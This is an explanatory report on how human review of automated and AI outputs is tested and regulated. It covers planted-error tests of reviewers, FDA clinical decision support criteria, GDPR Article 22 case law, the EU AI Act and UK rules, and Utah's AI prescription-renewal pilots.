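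Reviewers also learn to recognise planted errors that are repeated. The airport used collections of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% of them each year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends a large collection that represents the items screeners should find. Immediate feedback makes the problem worse by showing reviewers which items were planted, but it also seems to help keep them alert. A bank could compare reviewers' scores on new and old planted errors to see whether they had memorised the old ones.

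Even realistic planted errors represent only the mistakes somebody thought of. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether these tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real operations. The covert tests at the airport are the closest evidence, but those screeners usually worked at the X-ray screen for only about 20 minutes at a time and were looking for objects. A bank could run its own covert tests by having a colleague submit a false invoice, so the mistake arrives the way a real one would.

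### Keeping a planted error from taking effect

Some reviewers will approve the planted error, so something after the confirmation step has to stop it. Hsu and colleagues require the bank to block test actions before they take effect. The simplest way is for the payment software to check each approved payment against a list of planted payments that reviewers can't see. If that list fails to load, the software should hold all payments, because otherwise a fault in the test could send real money to the wrong account. Addressing planted payments to an account the bank owns would add a second protection.

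A planted error can still cause harm after the payment is blocked if other systems read the approval. The accounting system could record a debt that doesn't exist, and a model trained on approvals could learn from the planted error. Medical records are riskier still, because other staff can read a note before anyone signs it. Planting a false allergy in a real patient's chart would be hard to justify. Evans and colleagues used invented patients and kept the planted cases out of official reports.

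A planted error can cause trouble even when the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who spots a wrong account number may phone the supplier, so the software should reveal the test as soon as they reject the payment. If the bank created the error by altering a live payment, the original has to go back into the queue for a proper review, just as the screener looks at the bag again, so that the supplier still gets paid without a long delay.

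Reviewers need protection as well. According to Buser and colleagues, the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. A bank that disciplined someone for catching 12 of 20 planted errors would often be punishing bad luck, and it would give the rest of the team good reason to reject anything doubtful.

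## How law separates advice from automated decisions

Laws that separate advice from automated decisions rarely require testing reviewers with planted errors, which can show how often they catch mistakes. Under US device law, the distinction depends on whether the software's design lets a doctor check its recommendations. Under European data protection law, it depends on how heavily the final decision relies on the software. Utah has let a company start with a doctor approving every prescription renewal, on the understanding that the approvals will later stop.

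### Four criteria for advisory software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, and can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Software has to meet all four criteria:

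1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

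A human check is necessary for the exemption from FDA device regulation, but it isn't enough. For example, the agency does not plan to regulate a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a regulated device, however carefully the doctor reviewed its suggestion. Similarly, software can draft a summary of a radiologist's findings without being regulated as a device, but software that makes its own findings from the scan is a device.

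The fourth criterion comes closest to describing a proper confirmation step. The FDA recommends that developers list the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, show the relevant facts about the patient, and point out any that are missing. A doctor looking at the suggested antibiotic should be able to see which symptoms led to it and, for example, that the allergy field is blank. Few approval prompts for AI agents show nearly as much.

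But a doctor can follow all the reasoning behind a recommendation and still not learn that one of the inputs is false, such as the diabetes diagnosis that an AI scribe wrongly recorded.

### What the January guidance changed

Law firms disagreed about how far the FDA had loosened its policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, however, says the agency backed away from counting urgency and automation bias against software. The text of 29 January settles most of this disagreement.

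The FDA has loosened its policy most clearly for software that offers only one recommendation. It still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This protects the developer less than an exemption would. The National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. That could matter a great deal, since a developer whose product always shows a single answer has an obvious reason to think that no other answer is appropriate. A doctor who sees one answer also has no listed alternative to compare it with.

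The FDA still regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. It considers that such software fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The new leniency can apply to a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not to one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's guidance still covers automation bias. The agency describes errors of commission and omission much as Skitka did in the flight experiment, and adds that the bias gets worse when there is little time. It considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it applies the fourth criterion.

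The FDA moved its discussion of these factors from the third criterion to the fourth. JD Supra correctly reports the removal, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* is closer to the text in reporting that time-critical software is still a device and that the agency still stresses automation bias. The move has little practical effect, because software that fails any one of the four criteria loses the exemption. The new leniency for single recommendations doesn't help urgent software, since it applies only if the software meets the other criteria.

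### Designed for review

All of these criteria concern what the software is *intended* to do. A developer can meet the fourth by giving doctors a fair opportunity to review the basis for its recommendations, whether or not they do so. The FDA says in its nonbinding guidance that some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't ask for data on how often doctors using the product catch its errors.

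The FDA's concern about time mainly applies to decisions that are urgent for the patient, so it wouldn't clearly cover routine decisions that a hospital rushes. For example, a hospital could buy exempt software that suggests changes to patients' long-term drugs, then schedule so many patients that each doctor has ten seconds per suggestion. The doctor would have as little time to think as in an urgent case.

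People with the same opportunity to review advice can also behave very differently. Prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, which the FDA includes among its examples of exempt software. Physicians in the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, did worse with flawed advice even though they had the written case in front of them.

It is still reasonable to base the legal test on a product's design, because a regulator can examine the product before anyone uses it, and the developer controls the product but not the hospital's staffing. The drawback is that software can keep its legal status as advice while the people using it treat its output as a decision.

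### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

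Under 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated even if an employee approves each output. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor credit score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

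On that view, a computer produced a score that was only advice, and the bank then made the decision, possibly with a person involved. The woman would have had trouble getting an explanation from either company, because the agency hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly and was concerned that the narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

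In a pipeline, a later human step doesn't necessarily turn an earlier output into advice. For example, an insurer might buy fraud scores from a software company, and its clerks might refuse nearly every claim with a score above 80. By the court's reasoning, the software company may be making automated decisions about people it never deals with, even though the clerks sign the refusals. If so, it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 and would have to be able to explain its scores to claimants.

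The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and the easiest figure to obtain, the share of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses, is ambiguous. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100, its clerks may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and finding good reasons to refuse. A study could test this by giving clerks the same test files with different scores and checking whether their decisions change. The ambiguity may matter less to an applicant than to people studying reviewers, since she is refused either way and wants to know why.

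A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), addressed what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. Such an explanation gives the affected person a chance to review the decision. She may know, for example, that she repaid a debt listed as unpaid, just as the mother of the 17-month-old girl knew her daughter's weight.

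### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, a term the FDA's guidance uses too.

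Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system, again largely to make review possible. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are sensible and match several of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have or what share of errors they must catch.

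The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Like an independent double-check, this can fail if both people look at the same poor photograph.

The Act also sets its own boundary between advice and decisions. A system used for one of the listed purposes can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile individuals are never exempt. A hiring tool that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, even if a manager reads every CV afterwards.

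None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so for now it has far more practical force.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

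The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The main provisions took effect in February 2026.

The change makes the test more explicit but loosens the restrictions on decisions that count as automated. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. A British insurer that refused to cover treatment on the basis of medical records would therefore still have strong reason to ensure that its doctors' involvement was meaningful,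 while an online lender could more easily acknowledge that its decisions were automated.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. In guidance on AI written under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers should play an active part, have the authority to go against the recommendation, and weigh all the available data and factors the system left out. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

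Of the rules here, this one comes closest to examining what reviewers do. The regulator has even suggested "mystery shopping", in which a company plants errors by feeding in misleading data, then checks whether reviewers disagree with the resulting output. Routine agreement is a fair reason to ask for better evidence of careful review, though it doesn't prove carelessness.

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. It is therefore less certain in Britain than in Germany how the new test applies to a lender that relies on another organisation's score.

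### Utah's prescription renewals

Most of these rules are written for pipelines that either have a human step or lack one, but Utah has approved a programme in which the human step is temporary. The state announced in January 2026 that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

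The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers fit the software's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

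Physicians' involvement then shrinks in stages. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a similar plan for a second company, Nolla Health. Since October, Nolla's software has been choosing new prescriptions from eight acne creams and gels.

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
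| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

The software's recommendation is advisory at the first stage, but sending it to the pharmacy is an automated action at the second, even if the software has not changed. A review after it is sent can still stop a 90-day supply of the wrong blood-pressure drug, but may come too late for a patient who is bleeding.

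The agreement is unusually explicit that the person named on a prescription may not have decided to issue it. Utah promised not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals. It also promised not to pursue certain violations by health professionals whose only role is to be the "named prescriber" and who rely on the AI without dealing with the patient directly. HealthDay reports that Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name although no clinician writes them.

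The 250-patient stage may last longer than the signed agreement suggests. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If Becker's is right and those are the classes used, physicians would approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance before every class had completed this stage. State officials can amend the plan in writing, so both versions may have been correct at different times.

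Reaching the number isn't supposed to be enough, either. In its letter to the state medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promises that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage. The agreement names the safety measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the scores Doctronic has to reach.

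Even a perfect record over 250 patients would be modest evidence. If none of 250 renewals contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. If 1,250 patients had no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

### What the pilot has found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state released after five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals and sent 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious, and the state said it welcomed caution in a new system.

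Without the physicians, those 65 renewals would presumably have gone straight to a pharmacy. Many might have turned out fine once the physician had seen the result, so not all 65 were necessarily wrong. The 655 weren't necessarily right, either, because physicians judged them from information the AI had gathered and couldn't know about a symptom it had failed to ask about. The 91% agreement rate may also partly reflect how readily physicians accept a recommendation, and the pilot's terms don't provide for planted errors to measure that.

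*Who renews your prescription?* (2026), from the physician's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, relays more recent figures from an October investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two reviewers both disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The newsletter doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed, but the rate would be about 2.2% if it was 600 and about 0.6% if it was all 2,317.

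Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah has only begun to check these figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. According to Doctronic's analysis, the cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

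The pilot's current stage is harder to establish. The state said physicians were still approving every renewal in May, and The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press story, reported the same in July. The company hoped to end those approvals soon. The agreement's 12 months ended in late October, though it can be extended once, by up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in mid-November. "Completed by the AI" might mean that the AI sent those renewals itself or only that it finished its assessment, so the figure doesn't show whether the second stage has begun.

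### What the software can't see

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They hadn't been consulted, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), and they worried that Doctronic was renewing drugs for patients nobody had seen. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason was sound in April, but the board objected to a programme designed to end that review.

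The same difficulty arises in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record. Pharmacy data show what a patient has collected, but not whether the patient's kidneys have got worse or a specialist stopped the drug last month. The office accepted that this information matters most in chronic disease, the pilot's focus. It nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason.

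The office said compulsory records would add little safety because physicians were approving every renewal and the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first reason stops applying when the second stage begins. The second is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values before it renews blood thinners such as apixaban, and a blood test on file for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Both of these drugs were on the list. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

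Doctronic's software is supposed to pass difficult cases to a physician. But researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic point out in JAMA Internal Medicine that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient with failing kidneys and no symptoms may answer every question truthfully and still look like a routine case.

Federal law might have provided another check. The FDA's exemption covers advice to health professionals, and its guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. A system that issues prescription renewals by itself would be difficult to fit into the exemption, since no doctor reviews its decisions. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's had earlier reported that the FDA considered the matter outside its purview.

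### Whether to keep a doctor in every decision

Hospital executives argued in May 2026 that having humans review every AI output is unworkable, and simple arithmetic supports their claim. If a hospital group's systems produce 20,000 drafts, scores and suggestions a day and each takes a minute to check, the group needs about 42 clinicians who do nothing else for eight hours. At ten seconds each, it needs only seven, but the checks are probably not worth much.

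Opponents hold that a physician must place each consequential order. Utah's medical board, for example, considers prescription renewals a task for licensed practitioners. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their situation has often changed. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, fears that renewals are only the beginning and asks whether diagnostic tests will come next. A few months later, Utah also approved new prescriptions for acne.

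Another argument concerns responsibility. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and malpractice insurance. When the renewal is automated, the JAMA researchers count five parties who share responsibility, including the patient, who accepted the terms of service. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But the company's published terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed to delete the denial of liability and lift the cap for the pilot's renewals.

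Utah's best reply is that a physician's order often involves little review. The policy office notes that a covering clinician in an ordinary clinic may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists supply a limited refill from dispensing records when they can't reach the prescriber. If the human step is already close to a formality, replacing it with software that asks every patient eight sets of questions could be an improvement. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the pilot provides no evidence for this. The office concedes that the comparison isn't a complete defence, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them.

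The executives object to reviewing everything, and the physicians want to keep reviewing only the orders that matter, so their positions are closer than they sound. They disagree about orders that are both common and consequential, such as renewals of blood thinners. For these orders, the pilot's results count against removing physicians soon. Physicians wanted more information for about one in eleven recommended renewals, so a careful reviewer still finds something fairly often. If a later version reduced that to one in a thousand, the case for approving each renewal in advance would be much weaker, and people would also be worse at spotting the exceptions.

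Withdrawing review also reduces what the state can learn. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month at the final stage and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem. The state required August AI and Expect Fitness, which it approved in October, to get written permission before reducing human oversight. This requirement at least forces somebody to look at the results first, but it doesn't specify how good they must be.
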